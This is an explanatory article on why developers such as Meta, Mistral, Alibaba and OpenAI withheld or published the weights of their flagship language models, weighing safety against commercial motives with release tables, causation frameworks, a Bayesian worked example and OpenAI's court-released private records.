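# Safety and Commercial Reasons for Withholding Flagship AI Model Weights

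## Which developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models?

A trained large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model's answers are good. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone may download and run the model, and it is called an open-weight model. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests and get answers back. A closed model is one that the public can reach only through the developer's own products, API or private contracts.

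Several companies that became known for publishing weights later withheld those of their flagships, their most capable models. OpenAI was the first. Its last open language model before 2025 was GPT-2, from 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. In August 2025 it published the weights of two gpt-oss models, but not those of its flagship, GPT-5, which it released the same week. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Alibaba closed flagships later, though none of the three switched entirely to closed models.

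### What a holder of weights can do

An API user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The provider runs everything in between, so it can log and filter requests, raise the price, close an account or switch the model off. Someone who has the weights can run the model with nobody watching, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it to fit smaller machines, or merge it with another model. People do all of this. The page for Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* on the download site Hugging Face lists about 91,000 downloads in a month, 13 fine-tuned versions, 34 compressed ones and one merger with another model.

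Providers protect hosted models partly with separate software that screens requests and answers, and this software stays on their servers when they release the weights. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4, it warned that teams hosting the model themselves would have to build their own protections. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so they remain in a downloaded model, though anyone who has the weights can weaken them with further training. Meta gave the downloadable version of its Muse Spark model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*.

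Downloading a model's weights does not give someone the hardware to run them. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, but the machine still has to store the whole model (Arab 48, *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي*, 2026). Meta suggests that enthusiasts use a pair of high-end Apple desktops. Everyone else can use a third-party host, a company that runs another developer's open-weight model and sells access to it. To the customer, this looks much like any other API, but the original developer no longer runs the service and may earn nothing from it.

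Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. A developer can delete its own copy of the file, but it can't reach the copies on other people's disks. Mistral had a harmless case of this with Medium 3.5, whose first release contained a wrong configuration setting that hurt performance on long texts. Mistral corrected its own files, but had to warn users that compressed copies made before the fix still carried the error. Mistral has also retired its 2024 model Large 2 from its own service, but anyone who kept the file and has the hardware can go on using it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) still lists how much graphics memory the weights need, from 297 gigabytes at full precision down to 75 in compressed form.

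### Open-weight, open-source and private access

News reports often call open-weight models "open source", though most don't fully qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires free redistribution and access to source code, among other things. Meta's Llama 2 did not meet that definition. SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* explains that companies with more than 700 million users needed a separate licence from Meta, and that nobody could use Llama to train other models. Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows nearly any use, but gave no information about the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the model but can't rebuild it.

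Licences differ most in their terms for large companies. Some contain a revenue gate, a clause that requires firms above a stated revenue to get a separate agreement. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the coding model Devstral 2, withdraws all rights to the weights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, Meta's threshold for Muse Spark Open is $20 million a year and applies only to businesses that want to sell access to the model or its derivatives. A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run Muse Spark Open internally without a separate agreement, but not Devstral 2.

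Developers that withhold weights also differ in how much access they allow. Mistral published no weights for Medium 3 when it launched the model in May 2025, but enterprises could host it themselves (Willison, 2025). The weights could therefore leave Mistral's servers, but only under contract with a known customer. Meta was much stricter with the first Muse Spark, which it put in its own assistant and offered to selected partners through a private API preview. This made the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026).

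### The releases, by date

The table covers the main flagships of the developers that once released such models with open weights, and some models that stayed open. It begins in 2023, when OpenAI had already been withholding the weights of its leading models for years.

| Developer | Model | Date | Weights published? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | July 2023 | Yes | Meta's own, with a limit for very large companies |
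| Meta | Llama 3 | April 2024 | Yes | Llama 3 Community License |
| Meta | Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | April 2025 | Yes | Llama 4 Community License |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No | None |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | No | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Yes | Meta's own, with a revenue gate for API sellers |
| Mistral | Large | February 2024 | No | None |
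| Mistral | Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Yes | Mistral Research License |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | No | Private contracts |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | Yes | Modified MIT, with exceptions for high-revenue companies |
| Mistral | Large 4 | 6 October 2026 (API) | Yes, on 29 October | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |
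| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Before July 2026 | No | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 (API) | Promised for the following week | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 (app and API) | Yes, after launch | Unconfirmed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | By September 2026 | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | V4 | By spring 2026 | Yes | Permissive, MIT-style |

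Meta comes closest to a real switch from open to closed weights. Muse Spark was its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, and opened its first paid API, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports. It partly reversed course on 10 August, when it published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released those weights about nine weeks later, on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then Muse Spark was only Meta's second-best model. Three days earlier Meta had launched its best, Muse Wonder, which developers can reach only through Meta's API and its coding product,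 as The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model* reports.

Mistral has alternated between withholding and publishing the weights of its strongest models. Less than a year after its founding, it launched the first Large as a closed flagship, and within five months it published the weights of Large 2 for research use only. The two Medium models of 2025 were proprietary, according to dsebastien's product notes, *Mistral Medium*. In December of that year, Mistral AI announced Large 3 as its most capable model to date and released the weights under Apache 2.0. The two big releases of 2026 also have public weights, but their licences are more restrictive. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service needs a commercial agreement with Mistral, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. Mistral was therefore withholding the weights of its strongest model in the summer of 2025, but it no longer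 does so.

Alibaba released the weights of its smaller Qwen models and sold access to the largest, the Max class, as a service. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max was to be the first exception and implies that Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max had been closed. The table lists only the promise to release Qwen3.8-Max's weights, because promised dates can slip, as Meta's did.

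Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 all launched with paid access first and the weights to follow. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its app and API while developers waited for the download, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. By September, SiliconANGLE was reporting on comparisons that ranked it among the leading open-weight models. For Large 4 the gap was 23 days, during which Mistral said it was completing security tests, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. A snapshot can therefore mislead, since Large 4 was closed on 20 October 2026 but open on 30 October.

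Some developers kept releasing their weights. DeepSeek distributes its models under permissive licences, and its V4 was already on the market when Mistral released Medium 3.5, as a price comparison in heise online's *Mistral AI* shows. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also has public weights. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* lists it among the models available to Mistral's customers, so Mistral in effect hosts a Chinese competitor's model.

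Given this record, it is more useful to ask why a developer withheld a particular model at a particular time than to ask why Meta closed its models. If the developer later released the weights of that model or a closely related one, a second question is what had changed.

### Two explanations

Writers mostly explain these decisions by safety or commercial concerns, and both can apply at once. According to SoylentNews, Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's AI research centre, mentioned both in a single 2023 interview, citing the potential cost of openness to Meta's business and the need for care when nobody knows what harm a release could do.

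The safety explanation is that developers cannot recall a model's weights once they release them. A capable model could help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. If the developer offers the model only through an API, it can monitor for such attempts, block them, cut off the user and fix safeguards that fail. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and a determined user can train the model to stop refusing. According to this explanation, a developer withholds the weights when it judges release too dangerous, and publishes them when tests go well or when comparable models are already available and another would add little danger.

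The commercial explanation is that developers recover the cost of training largely by selling access to their models. When the weights are public, a third-party host can sell the same model without having paid to train it, and rivals can build on it. A developer that keeps the weights private can set the price. Meta charges $4 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, whereas customers for Muse Spark Open can choose among at least seven API providers. On this account, a developer withholds the weights of a model that people will pay for unless wide adoption is worth more to it than the lost sales.

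## How can a motive be inferred from what a developer does?

Safety and commercial motives can both lead a developer to withhold its flagship model's weights, so the decision to withhold them isn't enough on its own to show which motive is at work. Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they buy. Their approach, called revealed preference, treats a choice as evidence of what the chooser cares about, and it works best when the chooser has to give something up. A shopper who pays double for organic eggs reveals much more about their preferences than one who buys them at the same price as ordinary eggs. For AI developers, the informative cases are those in which a company worried about danger would act differently from one worried about revenue.

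### Kinds of reason

A stated reason is one the developer gives in public. A contributing reason played some part in the decision. A decisive reason is one without which the developer would have chosen differently. A sufficient reason would have led to the same choice by itself.

A developer can sincerely believe that its model is dangerous and still withhold the weights for commercial reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives a similar example of someone who vacuums early in the morning. She may think she has two reasons, that she'll have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of them. Proof that the model is dangerous therefore doesn't show why the developer withheld the weights.

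Employment lawyers regularly deal with mixed motives, since an employer may have both a lawful and an unlawful motive for the same dismissal. Fleming, in *Mt. Healthy, Causation and Affirmative Defenses*, quotes the US Supreme Court's rule for employees who say that their employer punished them for protected speech. Once the employee shows that the speech was a motivating factor, the employer has to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. This tests whether a reason was decisive, and it works just as well when the reason is safety or revenue. A decision can have more than one decisive reason. *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation* explains that, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Court held that a decisive cause need not be the only or even the main one.

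Some invented numbers make the possibilities easier to see. Suppose a developer puts the benefits of publishing a model at 10, and closes the model if its reasons for doing so add up to more than 10. (Real reasons may not add up this neatly.)

| Weight of danger | Weight of lost revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Danger is decisive and sufficient, and revenue makes no difference |
| 3 | 12 | Revenue is decisive and sufficient, and danger makes no difference |
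| 6 | 6 | Both are decisive, and neither is sufficient |
| 12 | 12 | Both are sufficient, and neither is decisive |

The bottom row is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates it with a firing squad. Alice's bullet goes through Ben's heart at the same moment that Cynthia's goes through his brain. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary.

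Legal theorists have a definition of cause that avoids the odd conclusion that neither woman had anything to do with Ben's death. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* sets out Richard Wright's proposal that a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each shot is enough by itself to kill Ben, so each is a cause. By the same definition, danger and revenue are both contributing reasons in the bottom row of the table, but revenue is not one in the top row because its 3 points are not necessary to any sufficient set.

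If safety and commercial reasons were each enough to make a company withhold its weights, proving that it stood to make money doesn't refute its safety claim. Even if the company proves that the hazard was serious, it hasn't shown that it would have published the weights without that hazard.

A safety researcher, a head of sales and a lawyer at the same company may all want the weights kept private for different reasons, and the person who writes the announcement may have had no say in the decision. The company may therefore have no single motive, but it still makes sense to ask whether it would have published the weights if its safety staff had not objected. The answer depends on who had the power to decide. If the chief executive had already settled on a paid service, the researchers' objections made no difference, however sincere they were. If the researchers had a veto and used it, their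 reasons can be treated as the company's.

### Six tests

The table lists six things that outsiders can look for, with the answer that each explanation predicts.

| Question | If safety was decisive | If commerce was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Did a hazard finding come before the decision? | Yes, or at least a specific forecast of danger | Not necessarily |
| Do paying customers get the weights? | Rarely, and only after security checks | Yes, if they pay enough and can't resell them |
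| What do the licences on its open models restrict? | Dangerous uses | Competitors' revenue |
| Does the choice change when a rival opens a similar model? | Yes, if the rival's model is about as dangerous | Yes, if the rival's model takes customers |
| Does the developer close harmless models too? | No | Yes, if people will pay for them |
| Does the developer bear a cost? | Yes, for instance by delaying its own product | No, it sells access straight away |

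If safety and commercial concerns are each enough reason for a developer to withhold a model's weights, the developer should leave evidence of both, such as an early hazard finding and a paid service ready to launch.

Dates are fairly easy to check but easy to misread. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and gave access to selected technology partners instead. The finding is specific and fits the decision, as we would expect if the motive was safety. However, the finding and the decision became public together, so the report's date doesn't show which came first inside the company. It would help to know when the company set its prices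 or hired its sales staff. If that happened months before anyone tested the model for danger, the test results probably didn't determine whether the company withheld it.

Sales of weights to paying customers, such as Mistral's with Medium 3, look like strong evidence of a commercial motive, because the developer gives up much of its control over the copies. Such sales could still fit a safety motive, since a bank under contract is much less likely to build a weapon than an anonymous downloader, but every extra copy is one more that somebody can steal. If the developer turns away firms that could pay but can't protect the file, it is probably worried about misuse.

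Commercial restrictions in a licence are decent evidence that revenue matters to the developer, but a ban on dangerous uses is weak evidence that it worries about danger. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) notes that some developers add commercial restrictions like those in Llama 2's licence. A large company with lawyers and assets will usually obey such terms, but criminals won't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that limits on how people use open weights are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. A developer that fears misuse may therefore not bother with them, and one that doesn't can easily add them anyway. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the Swiss model of that name has a permissive licence, but users must accept a use policy before they can download it. This creates a useful record of who agreed to the policy but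 wouldn't stop anyone determined to break it. Licences also apply only to models that the developer publishes, so they reveal its general concerns and bear only indirectly on why it closed another model.

### What happens when a rival opens a model

The best statistical evidence on release decisions concerns rivals and is ambiguous. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) analysed 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model that beat the best existing open model by 10 points out of 100 was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the model's absolute score made practically no difference. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than other organisations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open one than other for-profit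 developers. Habibi attributes this to big technology companies having more products of their own that benefit from outsiders' improvements.

This pattern could reflect either a commercial motive or a safety motive. Customers will pay for a model only if they can't get something as good for free, so a developer has a commercial reason to withhold a model with a big lead. But a developer that cared only about safety might do the same if it judged releases by marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. It would then withhold a model with a big lead and publish one without. The result is weak evidence against the idea that developers close models simply because they are very capable. It is weak because MMLU doesn't measure whether a model can help with an attack, and the data end before the releases of 2025 and 2026.

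The comparisons a developer makes can help distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biological hazards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A developer worried about marginal risk would want this comparison, while one worried about sales would compare prices and downloads. Published comparisons don't settle the question, though, because a company can make both kinds and publish only the first.

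In economic models, profit alone can lead a developer to close its AI models and later reopen them, so this sequence doesn't by itself show that the developer was worried about a danger that has since passed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as something a developer adjusts in response to competitors. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze a case with a developer, a customer that builds an app on the developer's model, and a rival that arrives later. They define openness as all the information, tools and rights that help customers adapt a model, including downloadable weights. Openness makes the app easier to build, but it also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival.

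The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns about this model by using it. If the customer learns little, it will leave anyway, so the developer opens everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer learns more, the developer can keep it by restricting openness. If the customer learns a great deal, that experience gives it much of its reason to stay, and the developer can cut its fee and open up again, though not completely. Safety plays no part in these choices. A reversal like Alibaba's with Qwen3.8-Max therefore isn't evidence of either a safety or a commercial motive until one knows what else had changed.

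### Harmless models and costly choices

In 2022 OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but kept those of its flagship private. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) mentions this as an example of a developer treating different models differently, and says that business strategy and views about risk both shape such choices. Whisper doesn't help much to distinguish the two motives, because it was both less dangerous than the flagship and less important to OpenAI's business. A better test would be a harmless model that people pay for, such as a good translation system, because safety would be no reason to withhold its weights. An old flagship that newer open models have overtaken is also informative, since publishing its weights would add little danger. If the developer still keeps them private, the reason is probably something other than danger, though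 it could just be the work of preparing a release.

The cost test comes from the theory of costly signals. Someone who cares deeply about an issue may find this hard to prove, because people who care less have a reason to pretend. The standard solution, given in Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care*, is to do something so costly that only a person who really cared would do it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is for AI companies to signal good intentions without acting on them.

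A policy brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and describes four ways to make a signal costly. A developer can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money upfront, for example on testing facilities. It can take on a continuing expense, such as regular verification. Or it can pay for something whose cost it may later recover, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

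By this standard, withholding weights while selling API access is weak evidence of a safety motive. It may well be the right thing to do for safety, but a company with no safety concerns might do the same to make money. Holding back the whole product is stronger evidence because it gives up that income. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back its chatbot. If so, the choice was expensive. But this is Amodei's own account, and a reputation for caution is useful to a company that competes partly on safety.

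Even when a developer gives up revenue by restricting a model, that shows only that something mattered more to it than immediate revenue. OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government may have been worried about safety, but the limited release doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the request.

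### A worked example

None of the six tests settles a case by itself, so an analyst needs a way to combine them. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities using new evidence. They wrote for political scientists who try to explain single events, such as Chile's 2005 tax reform. The analyst lists the rival explanations, gives each a starting probability, and estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

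An imaginary developer withholds its flagship model's weights from the public. It then sells them to customers who run the model on their own machines, and launches a paid API within three months. The probabilities below are also invented.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of selling weights | Chance of a paid API | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety was decisive | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 9% |
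| Commerce was decisive | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 75% |
| Either was sufficient | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 15% |

The chance of selling weights is low in the bottom row because a danger serious enough on its own to keep the model closed should also discourage the developer from handing out copies. Multiplying the three numbers in each row gives about 0.017, 0.133 and 0.027. Dividing each product by their total, about 0.177, makes the results add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding.

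Most of the shift comes from the sale of weights. The API does not help distinguish the bottom two rows, because a developer with two sufficient reasons wants revenue as much as one that cares only about revenue.

The answer also depends heavily on a guess about how likely a developer that wants revenue is to sell its weights. Few companies sell their weights at all, and such a developer may find an API much simpler. If the chance is 0.2 rather than 0.5, the results become about 17, 55 and 28 percent. Commerce is still ahead, but now only slightly more likely than not.

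The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, pass on statisticians' advice to report results for different starting probabilities, or to report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. With the original numbers, the evidence is 8 times as probable if commerce was decisive than if safety was. A reader who started with 80 percent for safety and 10 percent for each alternative would end with about 45 percent each for safety and commerce. In their earlier paper, Fairfield and Charman suggest that strongly decisive evidence should have a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, far above the 8 to 1 here.

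The numbers can be multiplied only if each one takes account of the evidence before it. The 0.8 for a paid API has to be the chance that a developer launches one given that it already sells weights. If nearly every company that sells weights also sells API access, whatever its motive, the right number might be 0.9 in all three rows. The API would then add no information, and the results would be about 14, 71 and 14 percent, the same as from the sale of weights alone. News coverage can lead to a much larger error. If five newspapers reported the same contract for weights, an analyst who counted the reports as five separate discoveries would turn a ratio of 5 to 1 into one of 3,125 to 1.

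Company statements can also go into the calculation, but only as evidence that the company said something, not that it is true. Fairfield and Charman recommend asking how likely the speaker would be to say it under each explanation. Many companies would rather talk about safety than revenue whatever their real reason, so a safety statement usually has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. An admission that the company withheld the weights for commercial reasons would be stronger evidence, since a company has less incentive to invent it.

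The three explanations also omit the case in which danger and revenue were both necessary, and the case in which a government asked for the decision. Fairfield and Charman say that if either turns out to be plausible, the analyst should add it to the list, assign new starting probabilities and begin again.

### Limits

Better calculations can't make up for having so few cases. OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba each closed flagships in different circumstances, and four companies are too few to show a reliable pattern. Habibi's 86 models give an average across many developers, which is a poor guide to why one company closed one model.

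Companies also choose what to disclose. They often publish safety tests when they launch a model but rarely publish their internal discussions of its price, so the public record probably makes safety look more important than it was. The opposite bias is also possible, since a company might keep quiet about a hazard because the details would help attackers. The absence of a published finding is therefore only weak evidence that no one found anything.

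Finally, keeping a model closed is in effect an ongoing decision, and the developer's motive for it can change. A hazard the developer discovers in June can't explain why it closed the model in April, but may be why the model is still closed in July.

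## What did OpenAI's private records show about its stated reasons?

For most developers, outsiders can see only public statements and conduct. For OpenAI, they can also compare what its leaders told the public with what they told each other, because private records came out after Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival, sued it in 2024. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes as evidence. OpenAI had already published some of the emails in its own defence.

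The comparison is incomplete because each side picked documents that helped its case. Their dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, and model weights came up only incidentally.

### The founding promise and the 2016 email

When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish everything, and the founders were privately planning an exception. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, now the chief executive, had emailed Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

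The best-known document is an email exchange from 2 January 2016. In it, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, complained to Musk that he and his colleagues kept praising open-source AI in interviews even though it might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis linked to a blog post arguing this. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reprints court exhibits, reproduces the whole exchange.

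Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to the blog post's argument about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI's abilities. The argument was that if such a jump happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

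Critics seized on the bracketed remark, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been more of a recruiting tactic than a real commitment. That is a fair reading of the remark, which gives a self-interested reason for sharing. But Sutskever's reason for sharing less later was safety, and he gave it when OpenAI was a new non-profit with no product to protect.

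The email is still limited evidence. People choose their words in private too, and Musk was already worried about AI, so a safety argument was likely to please him. Sutskever was writing about a hypothetical future system, and his argument doesn't obviously apply to a text generator that might write fake news.

OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a blog post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source its most advanced AI. The quotation stops just before the bracketed remark about recruitment. However, the emails OpenAI released included that remark, as VentureBeat reported at the time, so the shorter quotation is not evidence of a cover-up.

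### GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a language model over safety in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was publishing only a much smaller version because of concerns about malicious uses. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. The complaint was reasonable, since OpenAI had predicted misuse but had not documented any.

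In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, it had already published a version 8 percent of the full model's size, and it followed this with one about a quarter of the size and then a larger one. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, they found that its output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect, but OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions already in circulation. OpenAI eventually published the full weights, and it later told a US government agency that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to do so.

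OpenAI's leaders were thinking about money at the time. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough funding for about two years and that he was working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft. A month earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer had described OpenAI's planned new structure as a vehicle for monetising its intellectual property. That account comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath (2026) quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

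Even so, safety is the better explanation for GPT-2. OpenAI eventually gave the model away, which is some evidence that it did not plan to sell it, though five other groups had replicated the full model by then, reducing both the danger that publication would add and the price that anyone would pay for GPT-2. Researchers with much less to sell also made similar choices. A team from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built a comparable model, GROVER, and held back its large versions, as OpenAI noted in its six-month update.

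### The 2019 change of structure

In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit that could take investment and pay a capped return. Its leaders said they needed the money for computing power, and the private emails support this. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running expenses over the following year. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area. In January 2018 his co-founder Greg Brockman reported that donors were interested but that investors had a "very large appetite". Altman also told the jury in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios'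 *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The records also show motives that OpenAI did not state publicly. Brockman asked himself in his diary what would take him to a billion dollars. In his deposition he said that the mission came first, but he conceded that the money "definitely mattered". In September 2017 he and Sutskever apologised to Musk and Altman for letting the prospect of a financial return within a few years drive their decisions in the negotiations over a for-profit company. The fact that they were apologising makes the admission more credible.

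None of this is directly about weights, since a company with investors can still publish its models, but it affects how far a later safety claim can be trusted. OpenAI had nothing to gain financially from secrecy in 2016, whereas after 2019 it had investors who expected a return. Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board approved $2 billion but invested only half, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize".

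### GPT-3

OpenAI launched its first commercial product, the API for GPT-3 and other models, in June 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

OpenAI gave three reasons in an FAQ for not open-sourcing the models. The first was that commercial income would help pay for its work. The second was that the models' size made them hard for most people to run, and the third was that misuse is easier to deal with through an API.

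OpenAI listed revenue first, which is good evidence that it contributed to the decision, because a developer trying to hide its interest in revenue would be unlikely to list it first. The model's size is a good reason to offer an API but a poor reason to withhold the weights, since organisations with enough hardware could have run GPT-3 and everyone else would have been no worse off. Misuse is a serious reason and consistent with what OpenAI had said about GPT-2, but the statement doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld the weights because of misuse alone.

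Two years later, on 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI, a start-up known for open models, or anyone else did. He thought a release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from the court record.

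By late 2022, then, Altman did not see misuse as a decisive reason to withhold a model of GPT-3's ability. This could be because OpenAI had watched GPT-3 in use for two years, or because he expected someone else to publish an equivalent soon. Either reason would fit a safety policy based on marginal risk. Discouraging releases of other powerful models might improve safety, but making it harder for start-ups to raise money is plainly a competitive aim.

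Texts between Sutskever and Mira Murati, another senior executive, have the same tone. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to reach more developers and thought this would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to publish one. Neither mentions misuse in the messages that Heath quotes. A few months before the gpt-oss release, Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source (Fortune, 2025).

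### GPT-4

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing how it had built the model. Those reasons were for withholding technical details, not weights, but a company that won't tell its rivals how it trained a model has an even stronger competitive reason not to give them the model itself.

Musk's lawsuit claimed that OpenAI's secrecy was for commercial reasons, not safety, according to The Decoder. If his lawyers' filing is accurate, OpenAI was under commercial pressure. They say that Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion of investment, and that since 2021 Microsoft had held the right to commercialise any OpenAI model short of AGI.

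There is also testimony that OpenAI's safety reviewers did not fully control what happened to GPT-4. Tasha McCauley was on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In her deposition, she agreed that one reason was his failure to disclose that OpenAI had released a GPT-4 test in India without a review by its joint safety board with Microsoft. If OpenAI skipped that review, its safety staff are less likely to have had the last word on other decisions about the model. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who is now on the board, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit above safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but he joined in August 2024, well after the decisions on GPT-4.

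In 2022 OpenAI removed the words "open source" from its founding certificate. According to KTVU's report on the closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer said the company did this because it didn't want to speed up competitors. This is a reporter's summary of the lawyer's speech, so the exact wording is weak evidence. The motive could be commercial or about safety, since someone who fears a reckless race to build AGI would also want to avoid speeding up competitors.

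Commerce was probably a sufficient reason to keep GPT-4 closed. Safety may have been one too, but these records don't show it.

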